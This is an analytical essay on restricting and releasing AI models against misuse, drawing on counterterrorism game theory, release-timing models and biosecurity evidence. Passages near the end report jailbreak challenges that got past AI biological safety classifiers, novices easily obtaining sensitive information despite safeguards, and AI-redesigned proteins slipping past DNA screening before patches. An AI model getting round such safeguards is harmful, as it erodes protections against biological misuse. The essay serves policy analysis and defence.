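In one of their examples, the government has a budget of four, which it divides between raiding five possible hideouts at a cost of one each and protecting four targets at a cost of two each. The targets are worth 40, 7, 6 and 5. If the cell can see neither the protection nor the targets' values, the government's best plan is to make two raids and protect the most valuable target, and the expected damage is 2.7. If the cell can see only the protection, the best plan is four raids and no protection, and the expected damage is 2.9.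 If it can see both, the best plan is again the first one, but the expected damage rises to 4.2, because a cell that survives the raids attacks the target worth 7, the most valuable one left unprotected.

An AI model that scans networks for weaknesses, or works out which companies can afford a large ransom, would help attackers choose targets. This could increase harm even if the model didn't help anyone break in. Hospitals can make their defences harder to inspect, but restricting access to the model would also protect organisations that don't know anyone is inspecting theirs.

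### Transference and backlash

The models so far have one defender. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) adds a second country that faces the same terrorist group. Governments can take defensive measures, which make attacks require more resources or less likely to succeed, or proactive measures, which go after the group itself through raids, arrests and intelligence. Both governments first choose their measures. The group sees these choices, then divides its effort between the two countries.

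Successful attacks in a country equal γ(e) × f(l). Here l is the effort the group directs there, and f(l) rises with effort but ever more slowly. The country's defence is e, and γ starts at 1 and falls as defence improves. The group's total resources, L(m), shrink as the two governments' combined proactive effort, m, grows. The group shifts effort between the countries until the last bit brings the same payoff in both:

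*θ<sub>A</sub> γ<sub>A</sub> f′<sub>A</sub>(l<sub>A</sub>) = θ<sub>B</sub> γ<sub>B</sub> f′<sub>B</sub>(l<sub>B</sub>)*

The θ terms are the value the group puts on attacks in each country, and f′ is the number of extra attacks that a little more effort would bring. Better defence in country A lowers the left side, so the group moves effort to B (transference) until the two sides are equal again.

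For example, suppose the group values both countries equally, has 200 units of effort, and produces attacks equal to the square root of the effort spent in each. With no defence, each country suffers ten attacks. If A's defences stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the group moves effort from A to B. Attacks fall to about 3.2 in A and rise to about 12.6 in B. A's hardening reduces total attacks from 20 to 15.8, but the increase in B offsets nearly 40% of the reduction in A. Proactive measures that cut the group's resources by three eighths would produce the same total, with 7.9 attacks in each country.

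Proactive measures risk backlash, in which action against a group brings it recruits or support. After the US bombed Libya in April 1986, attacks on American and British interests rose sharply for three months, then returned to their earlier average within about a year. The basic equations leave out backlash, because in them more proactive effort always weakens the group. Refusing someone access to an AI model is unlikely to provoke violence, but it could send frustrated users to open-weight models, where no developer can see what they do.

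### What happened after airports got metal detectors

The best-known evidence of transference comes from metal detectors, which US airports and others introduced in January 1973. In Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's plot of transnational terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1990, skyjackings dropped steeply over the three years after the detectors arrived, while kidnappings and other hostage-takings rose greatly. Terrorist groups could plausibly substitute one for the other, because both can bring ransoms, prisoner releases and publicity. Kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than skyjackings, so the shift may have made the average incident deadlier.

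The drop didn't last either. Between 1978 and 1981, hijackers got round the detectors with plastic guns, and others around 1980 threatened to set themselves on fire with bottles of supposedly flammable liquid. Similarly, stronger security at US embassies in the 1970s and 1980s led to fewer attacks on embassy grounds and more on diplomats outside them.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, since anything else that changed in 1973 would affect the same counts. The evidence for a shift from skyjackings to kidnappings is fairly convincing, because skyjackings fell as soon as the detectors arrived and the two series often move in opposite directions in other years too. It is harder to estimate how many prevented skyjackings turned into other attacks, because some of the additional kidnappings might have happened anyway. That number is what matters when deciding whether one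 measure can replace another.

Evidence on whether attacks shift between countries is less settled. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler cite 2006 work by Walter Enders and Sandler as evidence that attacks moved from rich to poorer countries after the security upgrades that followed September 2001. Bhan and Kabiraj report that a 2006 study by Enders and Sandler, using data from 1968 to 2003, found no evidence that attacks moved to low-income countries.

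### When the measures become complements

In an earlier model, from *The Interplay Between Preemptive and Defensive Counterterrorism Measures* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2009), governments choose proactive measures first and defences second. Each country's defence is proportional to the remaining threat, so proactive measures that cut the threat by a fifth also cut each country's defence by a fifth. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler expect a weaker effect in the other direction. They argue that most defensive measures do little to reduce the need for proactive ones, especially against terrorists who will attack however well a country fortifies its targets. If that holds for AI misuse, restrictions can replace some hardening more easily than hardening can replace restrictions. The claim is weaker for hardening that makes attacks unprofitable everywhere, as good backups might.

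In other models, two measures within one country can be either substitutes or complements. *Terrorism Deterrence in a Two Country Framework* (2013) models governments that choose defence, research and development (R&D) and preemption. Defence and R&D can be strategic substitutes, meaning that more of one leads the government to choose less of the other, or strategic complements, meaning that it chooses more. The relation depends on the ratio of weighted expected damage in the foreign country to that at home. For R&D and preemption, it depends on the elasticity of damage, which is how strongly damage responds in percentage terms. These results describe what governments choose, not how much harm each measure prevents, so they don't directly show when hardening can replace access restrictions.

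In the three-site example, whether hardening and AI restrictions are substitutes or complements can depend on the attacker's next-best option. Suppose an AI restriction lowers the success rate at every site by 15%. Without hardening, it cuts the loss from 100 to 85, preventing 15. After 9.3 units of hardening, it cuts the attacker's best gain from 40 to 34, preventing only 6, so the measures are substitutes. But if the attacker could earn 35 from something harmless, they would attack for a gain of 40 but not for 34. The restriction would then prevent the whole loss of 40, compared with 15 without hardening, so the measures would be complements.

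This reversal happens only if hardening has already brought the attacker close to giving up. It is more likely with criminals who want money than with people determined to kill, who may prefer an attack to any harmless alternative. Bier likewise finds that the best allocation of defences can move first one way and then the other as the attacker's outside option becomes more valuable.

### Who pays for protection that everyone shares

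A government that guards its own embassies gets most of the benefit, while one that breaks up a terrorist group also protects every other country the group targets. Arce and Sandler (2005), in *Counterterrorism*, show that governments therefore tend to spend too much effort defending their own targets and too little on proactive measures, leaving all of them worse off than if they had acted against the group. However, when terrorists direct most of their attacks at one government, that government may gain enough from acting against the group to stop relying on defence.

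In Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's 2009 model, the country likely to preempt is the one that finds defence expensive, sometimes even when it is also worse at preemption. By the same logic, a country whose old hospital computers and many small utilities are expensive to defend would have more reason to restrict dangerous AI models, and better-defended countries would benefit without paying.

Trajtenberg (2004), in *Crafting Defense R&D Policy in the Anti-Terrorist Era*, concludes from a similar model that private owners who protect their own buildings push the risk onto others, so the government should spend enough on fighting terrorism at its source to remove the owners' incentive to harden. The shared measure then replaces individual hardening entirely. This conclusion assumes that hardening only moves attacks elsewhere. A hospital that installs a better lock may send the gang to another hospital,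 but one that keeps good backups reduces its own loss and, if enough others do the same, makes extortion less profitable everywhere. Backups and widely distributed patches may therefore be undersupplied, for the same reason as proactive measures.

### Attackers who can copy their tools

The attacker in Bier's model can strike only one target, and the group in Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model has a fixed stock of resources to divide. These limits produce transference, because effort spent in one place isn't available elsewhere. Software loosens these limits, because a gang with a working exploit can run it against thousands of organisations at almost no extra cost.

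If the attacker in the three-site example could strike all the sites at once, the undefended loss would be 200. Each unit spent on hardening the first site would prevent 10 of that loss, since no attack would move elsewhere. The first unit of the general measure would also prevent 10, or 5% of 200. With ten sites of each value, though, the first unit of the general measure would prevent 100, while a unit of hardening at one site would still prevent only 10. When attackers can strike every site at once, shared protection, whether a patch or a restriction, is therefore much more valuable if there are many targets.

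The models also treat the attackers' tools as useful only to attackers, but restricting AI can hinder defenders too. If a restriction stops 5% of attacks but slows defenders enough that the remaining attacks succeed 6% more often, total harm rises by about 0.7% (0.95 × 1.06 ≈ 1.007).

Bier's model also assumes that attackers see defences perfectly and that a stronger defence never makes a target more attractive, which leaves out hackers who enjoy breaking into the most secure systems. The general measure in the example keeps its strength, as a border post might from year to year, but a restriction on an AI model weakens at every site at once when the catch-up time runs out, so the timing of release matters.

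## Models of restricting first and releasing later

If attackers always eventually find another route to a restricted capability, the restriction mainly helps by giving defenders time to prepare, and whoever imposed it has to judge when to lift it. Toner makes this argument in words, and Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns parts of it into equations that show more exactly when it holds.

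### A fixed capability gets cheaper

Training the world's best AI model costs more every year, but matching an older one gets cheaper. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She therefore distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers whatever systems are most advanced at the time. A fixed-capability target covers one level of ability, such as being able to talk a novice through an attack on the power grid. Chip controls can work for frontier targets, because few groups can assemble hundreds of thousands of chips. Misuse is a fixed-capability problem, because someone who wants to attack the grid in 2030 needs only a model as good as the first one that could help.

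*Superintelligence Strategy* supports its case for nonproliferation by comparing AI chips with uranium, whose scarcity let states limit who could build a bomb. Toner asks what nuclear controls would look like if the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept falling. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would intrude on more people and work less well.

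The case for nonproliferation doesn't require controls to last for ever. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that offence has the advantage in biology and against infrastructure whose operators patch slowly, so giving everyone the same tools would help attackers first. It therefore opposes open weights for a model with expert virology skills. It also concedes that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution and only gains time to build resilience. Toner reads it as a plan to deny access indefinitely, but their views on how long controls should last are fairly close. She adds that other advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, often want only to delay open releases by a year or two. The remaining dispute is over how intrusive controls may become, and whether controls or defences should get most of the effort.

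In the two-barrier formula, the share of attackers with the model climbs towards 100% whatever the government does, so the outcome depends on how many attacks the defences stop by then. Toner would use the buffer to train infrastructure operators, build defensive software with the newest models before attackers get equivalents, and plan how an economy would recover from a large attack. For biology she suggests broad-spectrum antivirals, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She calls this a sketch, because she isn't an expert in either field.

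She says a buffer can be lengthened by delaying the date on which a capability becomes widely available, or by forecasting the capability sooner, because the buffer starts when people can see clearly what attackers will soon be able to do. Hardening that doesn't need the new model, such as offline backups, can start on the day of the forecast. She judged from OpenAI's published tests that the buffer had already started for models that help novices make known pathogens.

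Toner doesn't promise that any of this will work. If several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, together with economic and geopolitical upheaval, she thinks the odds are poor. New techniques could also end a buffer suddenly by making the models attackers already have much better at hacking. She leaves out loss of control, the danger that AI systems escape human direction, because people have long experience with tools in bad hands but none with machines more capable than they are. The exclusion affects when a restriction can end, because a government that restricts a model for fear of losing control of it has no reason to lift the restriction when hospitals finish patching.

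### Whom a restriction delays

The adaptation buffer is a single period that ends when the capability spreads, whereas Commey uses a separate period for each group. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model's weights, train a copy on its answers, buy access through intermediaries or turn to a comparable foreign model. Small hospitals and volunteer software maintainers often can't do these things. A third group, opportunistic attackers, won't make that effort but will use what is easy to get.

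The developer chooses among four policies:

- Controlled access keeps the model on the developer's own service, or behind a gate, indefinitely.
- A defender-first window gives selected defenders early access, then publishes the weights.
- Safeguarded open weights means publishing at once, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- Minimally restricted open weights means publishing at once with few safeguards or none.

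In Commey's model, each group has a constant chance per unit of time of obtaining an adequate substitute while a restriction lasts. A group with a catch-up rate of λ a year waits 1/λ years on average. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 and wait about a year on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.4 years. The chance of catching up within a year is 61% for these attackers and 50% for defenders.

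Commey compares the groups over the long run by adding up the time each one has the capability, counting later years for less. With a discount rate of ρ, a group that catches up at rate λ has an expected total of λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)). At the baseline ρ of 0.35, this is 2.09 discounted years for attackers and 1.90 for defenders. The total always rises with λ, so restriction gives attackers an access advantage exactly when they catch up faster than defenders.

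Immediate release gives everybody the model on the first day. At the end of the first year, the defenders' chance of having the capability is 50 percentage points higher than it would have been without release, and the sophisticated attackers' chance is 39 points higher. If the model is equally useful to both, release helps the defenders more, because they would otherwise have been slower to get the capability.

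### Why an attacker advantage doesn't settle the matter

This result compares attackers with defenders under a restriction, but the decision is whether to restrict or release the model. Even when attackers catch up faster, the baseline restriction still keeps the model from sophisticated attackers for about a year. It does far more against opportunistic attackers, who have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so release raises their access by nearly 100 percentage points.

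Releasing an AI model may also help attackers more than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, attackers catch up four times as fast as defenders (λ of 2 against 0.5), but the capability is five times as useful to them. After a year, release adds 0.68 units of expected capability to the attackers and 0.61 to the defenders, so the defenders' slower catch-up no longer gives them the larger gain. Publication is also irreversible, so Commey's formal model includes a one-time penalty for the open policies.

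In a simplified version, Commey derives the catch-up rate above which release beats control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sophisticated attackers would do $100 million of damage if they had the model permanently, and that an unbreakable restriction would be worth $60 million more than release, after counting opportunists, defenders and everyone else. A real restriction loses a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the $100 million as attackers catch up, where λ is the catch-up rate. Release becomes better once that share passes 60%, which at a ρ of 0.35 means a rate above 0.525, or an average catch-up time under about 1.9 years. If the unbreakable restriction were worth $80 million more than release, attackers would have to catch up in under nine months on average for release to be better. If it were worth over $100 million more, release would never be better, however quickly attackers caught up.

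The threshold falls if many independent defenders produce more protection than a few selected ones, because restricting access then means losing more protection. In this model, protection comes from defenders using the AI. A tight restriction therefore slows hardening that relies on the AI, such as finding and fixing flaws with it, even though the restriction is meant to give defenders time for that work. It does not slow making backups, segmenting networks or stockpiling masks, which can be done without the AI.

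### Two clocks and a deadline

A defender-first window gives defenders a head start only if they finish deploying protection before attackers catch up and before the developer publishes the model. If μ is the defenders' deployment rate, λ the attackers' catch-up rate and τ the length of the window in years, the probability of a head start is:

*P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)*

The fraction at the front is the chance that deployment comes before catch-up if there is no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the two happens before the window closes.

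With Commey's baseline rates, a μ of 2.5 and a λ of 0.95, defenders need 4.8 months on average and attackers need 12.6. A three-month window then gives defenders a head start about 42% of the time, a one-year window about 70%, and an unlimited window 72%. If defenders need two years on average (a μ of 0.5) and attackers need three months (a λ of 4), a one-year window gives defenders a head start 11% of the time, and so does an unlimited one. Extending the window helps when it is short compared with both average times. Otherwise, the ratio between those times limits the chance of a head start.

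The formula also shows when restriction and hardening make each other more effective. In the slow case, with an unlimited window, doubling the deployment rate raises the chance of a head start from 11% to 20%, a gain of nine points. If a stricter restriction has already halved the attackers' catch-up rate, the same doubling raises the chance from 20% to 33%, a gain of 13 points, so the two are complements. In the baseline case they are substitutes, because doubling the deployment rate adds 12 points by itself but only seven after the stricter restriction. For small changes, the switch comes where the deployment rate equals the catch-up rate. So a country whose hospitals patch much more slowly than attackers catch up has the most to gain from working on both, though its chance of a head start may still be poor.

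A good forecast can help defenders more than a longer window. Suppose defenders in the slow case have a year's warning and can use it for hardening that doesn't need the model. They then have a 39% chance of finishing before the capability exists. Including the one-year window afterwards, their total chance of a head start is 46%, compared with 11% without the warning. This supports Toner's advice to work on forecasting, at least for defences that can start early.

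The formula is less reliable for short windows because it assumes deployment can finish at any moment, even on the first day. If every hospital instead took exactly 4.8 months, the same average as in the baseline, a one-year window would still work about 68% of the time, but a three-month window never would. Commey also leaves out fixes that don't work and leaks by the selected defenders. The probability applies only to defenders inside the programme. If the programme admits half of a country's hospitals and 70% of those are ready in time, 35% of all hospitals have a head start, and attackers can switch to the others.

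### Which policy comes out best

The full simulation goes beyond this race and scores each policy by the benefits of access minus the harm and any one-time loss. At the baseline, the defender-first window scores highest at −1.067, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights at −1.112, with controlled access at −1.459. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but this isn't a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed.

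Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the catch-up rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the harm from irreversible loss. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Nobody has measured the inputs, and Commey calls the calibration illustrative. The percentages are shares of the combinations in a chosen range and don't measure how likely each policy is to be right.

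They also depend heavily on that range. When Commey narrowed the range of every input, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations. With wider ranges it was best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The pattern within the main set of combinations is more informative:

| Input | Policy | Share of wins, lowest quarter of the range | Share of wins, highest quarter |
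|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | Controlled access | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Attackers' catch-up rate relative to defenders' | Controlled access | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Benefits of wider access | Controlled access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Protection gained from wide participation | Safeguarded open weights | 26.8% | 60.4% |

Faster catch-up weakens the case for control, but over these ranges the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of access matter more. Arguments for release that rest only on the speed of determined attackers therefore deserve caution. The result also suggests that safeguards on open weights have some value, even though skilled users can remove them. At the baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's defensive value by 13%.

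Open release succeeds in Commey's simulations partly because of the inputs. Defensive reach, a measure of how widely defenders take part, is fixed at 0.18 under controlled access, 0.48 during a defender-first window and 1.00 with open weights. If a gated programme could recruit defenders as widely as publication does, control would do better than these shares suggest. If publication doesn't lead small hospitals to protect themselves, open weights would do worse. Similarly, in a test where both sides need time to put published weights to use but their delays differ, immediate safeguarded release beats the window only if defenders are ready sooner than sophisticated attackers.

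### An older deadline problem

Software security has faced a similar choice for decades. A researcher who finds a flaw can tell the software's maker in private and publish later. This gives the maker time to write a patch, but users remain unaware of the flaw while others may find it. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a planner who sets the length of this protected period and a software maker who responds to it. The length of the period affects how fast the maker produces a patch and how good the patch is, so bodies such as CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of flaws, can use the deadline to influence makers.

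Commey points out that a defender-first window has the same structure, with attackers catching up instead of someone independently rediscovering a flaw. But Commey assumes that the deployment rate doesn't depend on the length of the window, and the disclosure model suggests that it might. Suppose the window lasts a year, hospitals take a year on average to deploy, and attackers catch up at the baseline rate. The chance of a head start is then 44%. If shortening the window to six months makes hospitals deploy twice as fast, the chance rises to 52%.

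Deadlines probably work less well for AI models than for software flaws. One company is responsible for patching a flaw, and publishing the flaw embarrasses that company. Thousands of organisations would have to prepare for the release of an AI model, and many may not know about the deadline. A capable model also keeps finding new flaws after the known ones are patched, so defenders need to keep patching quickly.

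### When to lift a restriction

A fixed date is a poor guide to when a restriction has served its purpose, because that depends on two events that can come early or late. The next table uses the head-start formula to compare four rules, with the baseline rates for fast defenders and the two-year and three-month averages for slow defenders.

| Restriction ends | Head start, fast defenders | Average length | Head start, slow defenders | Average length |
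|---|---|---|---|---|
| After three months | 42% | 3 months | 8% | 3 months |
| After one year | 70% | 12 months | 11% | 12 months |
| When defenders have deployed | 72% | 4.8 months | 11% | 24 months |
| When defenders have deployed or attackers have caught up | 72% | 3.5 months | 11% | 2.7 months |

With fast defenders, a rule tied to deployment does slightly better than a one-year window and lasts less than half as long on average. With slow defenders, the same rule keeps the model restricted for two years on average, and in 89% of cases the sophisticated attackers catch up before the restriction ends. A regulator therefore has to track both deployment and whether attackers have caught up.

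When sophisticated attackers catch up first, lifting the restriction may still be wrong, because opportunistic attackers may still lack the capability. Commey gives a test for the case in which a hostile state already has an equivalent model. Releasing safeguarded open weights is better than restricting access if the yearly gains to defenders and other users, minus the yearly cost of extra opportunistic misuse, exceed the discount rate times the one-time loss from publishing. Suppose the gains are worth $10 million a year, the extra misuse costs $4 million a year, and the discount rate is 0.35. If the one-time loss is $15 million, the threshold is $5.25 million, so the net gain of $6 million a year justifies publishing. If the loss is $20 million, the threshold rises to $7 million and the model should stay restricted.

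For deployment, Commey recommends tying release to milestones such as tested patches, protected assets, coverage of the open-source components that other software depends on, and help for organisations that couldn't otherwise act. Counting the defenders with access is not enough, because a hospital can have an account for a year without changing anything on its network. The milestones should give more weight to targets where an attack would do more harm, since attackers will look for those still unprotected.

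Catch-up time is harder to observe because attackers don't announce when they catch up. The easiest substitute is the gap between the release dates of closed and open-weight models, but it can mislead. Commey cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which doesn't show when a particular gang can use the capability. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run its open-weight Kimi K3, so a small gang, or a small hospital, may be unable to run a model that anyone can download. On the other hand, a state that steals a closed model's weights may catch up well before any comparable model is public.

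A regulator would also need to know how many attackers would act only if the model were easily available, and how often the developer's safeguards block legitimate defensive work. Commey says nobody has yet measured either. A regulator deciding to keep or lift a restriction would name the groups affected and the evidence about each. It would review the decision if new foreign weights were published, models became much cheaper to run, users removed safeguards, or promised defences were not deployed. After a review it can tighten controlled access again, but it can't recall published weights. If the deployment of defences goes well, widening a gated programme in stages is therefore a safer first response than publishing the weights.

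If a model stays restricted until hospitals are ready, slow hospitals face no deadline, and the pressure that the disclosure model creates is lost. A regulator could instead set a deadline for the hospitals, as a condition of funding or insurance, and leave the release date open. Developers also have commercial interests in the decision. Commey notes that controlled access protects a developer's subscription revenue and its users' dependence on it, whether or not the restriction gives anyone a head start. Open release can win a company market share while others bear the harm from misuse. So neither kind of company should be the only judge of whether the milestones have been met.

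## Biological misuse: trials and tests of safeguards, screening and detection

A regulator who wants to lift a restriction once defences reach certain milestones has to measure those defences. In biology there are three. Someone who wants an AI model's help to make a dangerous virus must first get past the model's safeguards. They then usually have to buy DNA from a supplier that may screen the order. If they get past both, doctors and public health agencies can still detect and limit the outbreak. Researchers have run a large trial of how much models help beginners and a stress test of screening software. They have mostly studied the barriers one at a time, so estimates of how far one can make up for another still rely on calculation.

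### What a model adds for a beginner

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Written tests don't measure whether a beginner could use the same model to do the work by hand, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

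Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone had internet access. About half, chosen at random, also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The five tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was among the funders. The researchers consulted the funders on the design but gave them no authority over it.

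The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio between those rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting a beginner's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half.

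The interval is this wide because almost all participants failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, which ran the trial, adds in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

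More people succeeded at the separate steps, and the AI group did somewhat better on them. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the main results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of finishing the core sequence by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35.

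These figures give a rough estimate of how much a perfect safeguard on mid-2025 models would help. Without AI, 6.6% of beginners finish. Multiplying by 1.32 gives 8.7% with AI, so withholding the models would prevent about two successes in every hundred attempts. At the top of the range, it would prevent about nine. At the bottom, the models make beginners less likely to finish, so withholding them would help an attacker.

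The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and how weak depends on why the beginners failed. If they lacked manual skill, a better model would change few outcomes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which supports this explanation, since a video can show a technique that text can only describe. But SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and found frequent errors in the models' advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer models could well avoid such errors.

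Automation may also reduce the need for laboratory skill. In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, although people still had to keep the laboratory running (Hindustan Times, *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*). On the other hand, the trial by Hong and colleagues gave participants a stocked laboratory, whereas a real attacker would have to find the materials and the space. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

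### What the safeguards stop

Anthropic and OpenAI switch on stricter biological safeguards when they can't rule out that a model would give a beginner serious help. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The trial included Opus 4 without its classifiers, so it estimated how much help the model could give without those safeguards, not how much of that help they would prevent.

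In early 2025, Anthropic reported its own test of prototype classifiers that check both requests and answers. They cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. In a later public challenge, four participants got past all eight levels within about a week. The two results are compatible, because the 4.4% is a share of attempts and a determined person can make many. Someone who made 50 independent attempts, each with a 4.4% chance, would succeed at least once about 89% of the time, unless the company noticed and closed the account. A regulator would therefore need to know how quickly the company notices repeated attempts as well as how often the classifiers fail.

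*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) came closer to measuring what users experience. The study compared beginners who had AI with beginners who had only the internet on computer-based biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest problems. The group with AI was 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. This figure is self-reported, and the participants were answering test questions, which a filter that blocks only the most dangerous requests might have allowed by design. Even so, it gives regulators little reason to assume that safeguards turn most people away.

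The fourfold gain at a computer, with no clear gain at the bench, suggests that much of the remaining difficulty is in the physical steps. Better models may also weaken the next barrier, DNA screening. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) warns that AI agents may make many current DNA screening protocols inadequate without further patches, and links to a report by SecureBio, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian work at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, including the Hong trial. They have promoted DNA screening for years, so their doubts about it carry some weight.

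### A stress test of DNA screening

Generative AI tools can now redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether screening software would still recognise such proteins. They used an open-source AI tool to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins, according to heise online's *Study*, and ran them through four commercial screening systems. Thousands passed undetected. The researchers and the screening companies then wrote patches, and *The Paraphrase Project*, a page by the co-author Eric Horvitz, describes the updated software as greatly improved at identifying sequences that suppliers should restrict.

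The test was run entirely on computers. Nobody made the proteins, and many might not have worked, so the number that slipped through overstates how many dangerous products an attacker could have obtained. The test covered variants of proteins already on the lists. One scientist who commented on the study for the Science Media Centre thought predicting entirely new dangerous proteins would be a significant future challenge.

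The researchers held back knowledge of the weakness while the suppliers repaired it, and the companies shipped their fixes before the paper appeared. This is a small example of a head start working as intended. But a single patch becomes outdated. As the Hindustan Times article points out, somebody has to pay for regular updates and check that suppliers install them. A detection rate measured in 2025 is therefore a weak basis for relaxing a safeguard in 2027.

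### Who has to screen

Screening software only helps at suppliers that use it. Many large synthesis companies screen voluntarily, but others don't. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy from the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. Monrad and colleagues set a goal of more than 80% by 2030, which implies that the current share is lower, but neither figure measures that share.

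Nucleic acid synthesis screening began after researchers synthesised poliovirus from its published sequence in 2002. Private organisations wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In 2024 the US government made federal research funding conditional on using compliant suppliers, but a presidential order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that rule (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The replacement came on 5 November 2026.

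The new policy has stronger enforcement than the old framework, under which suppliers vouched for their own compliance. According to NTI, laboratories with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and test it with simulated attacks. Suppliers must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratories that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

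The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. Screening orders placed with DNA companies doesn't help if the customer owns such a machine, so the policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans, a co-author of the Wittmann study, describes vetting the buyers of these machines as one of several layers of control. This layer is still weak, and as far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

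*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the policy, reports the reactions of three American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts whether NIST will get the money to do the work in time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make DNA harder to misuse, but objects to its length threshold and its restriction to federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points to the many machines already in laboratories, which the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back.

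Congress could extend the duty to every supplier. In January, Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. A House bill followed in August and is in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). In June, scientists, technologists and former officials called for mandatory screening in a statement that the trade magazine GEN published as *Open Letter* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind backed it, according to ChinaTalk.

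Before the new American policy, no country legally required suppliers to screen, according to the blog The Counterfactual. British government guidance from October 2024 asks suppliers to screen but does not require it. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed duties for sellers of sensitive synthetic DNA as part of a Biotech Act, but these will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt them. Hopkins suggests that American requirements may still lead foreign suppliers to screen, because they will want access to the US market.

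### Coverage and detection

Suppose suppliers screen 80% of orders, and assume that well-maintained software catches 97% of the dangerous orders it checks. Screening would then catch 77.6% of dangerous orders and let about 22% pass. Perfect software would still let 20% pass, because a fifth of orders are never screened. If suppliers screened 95% of orders with the original software, only about 8% would pass. Extending coverage by 15 percentage points therefore reduces the share of dangerous orders that pass by about six times as much as perfecting the software.

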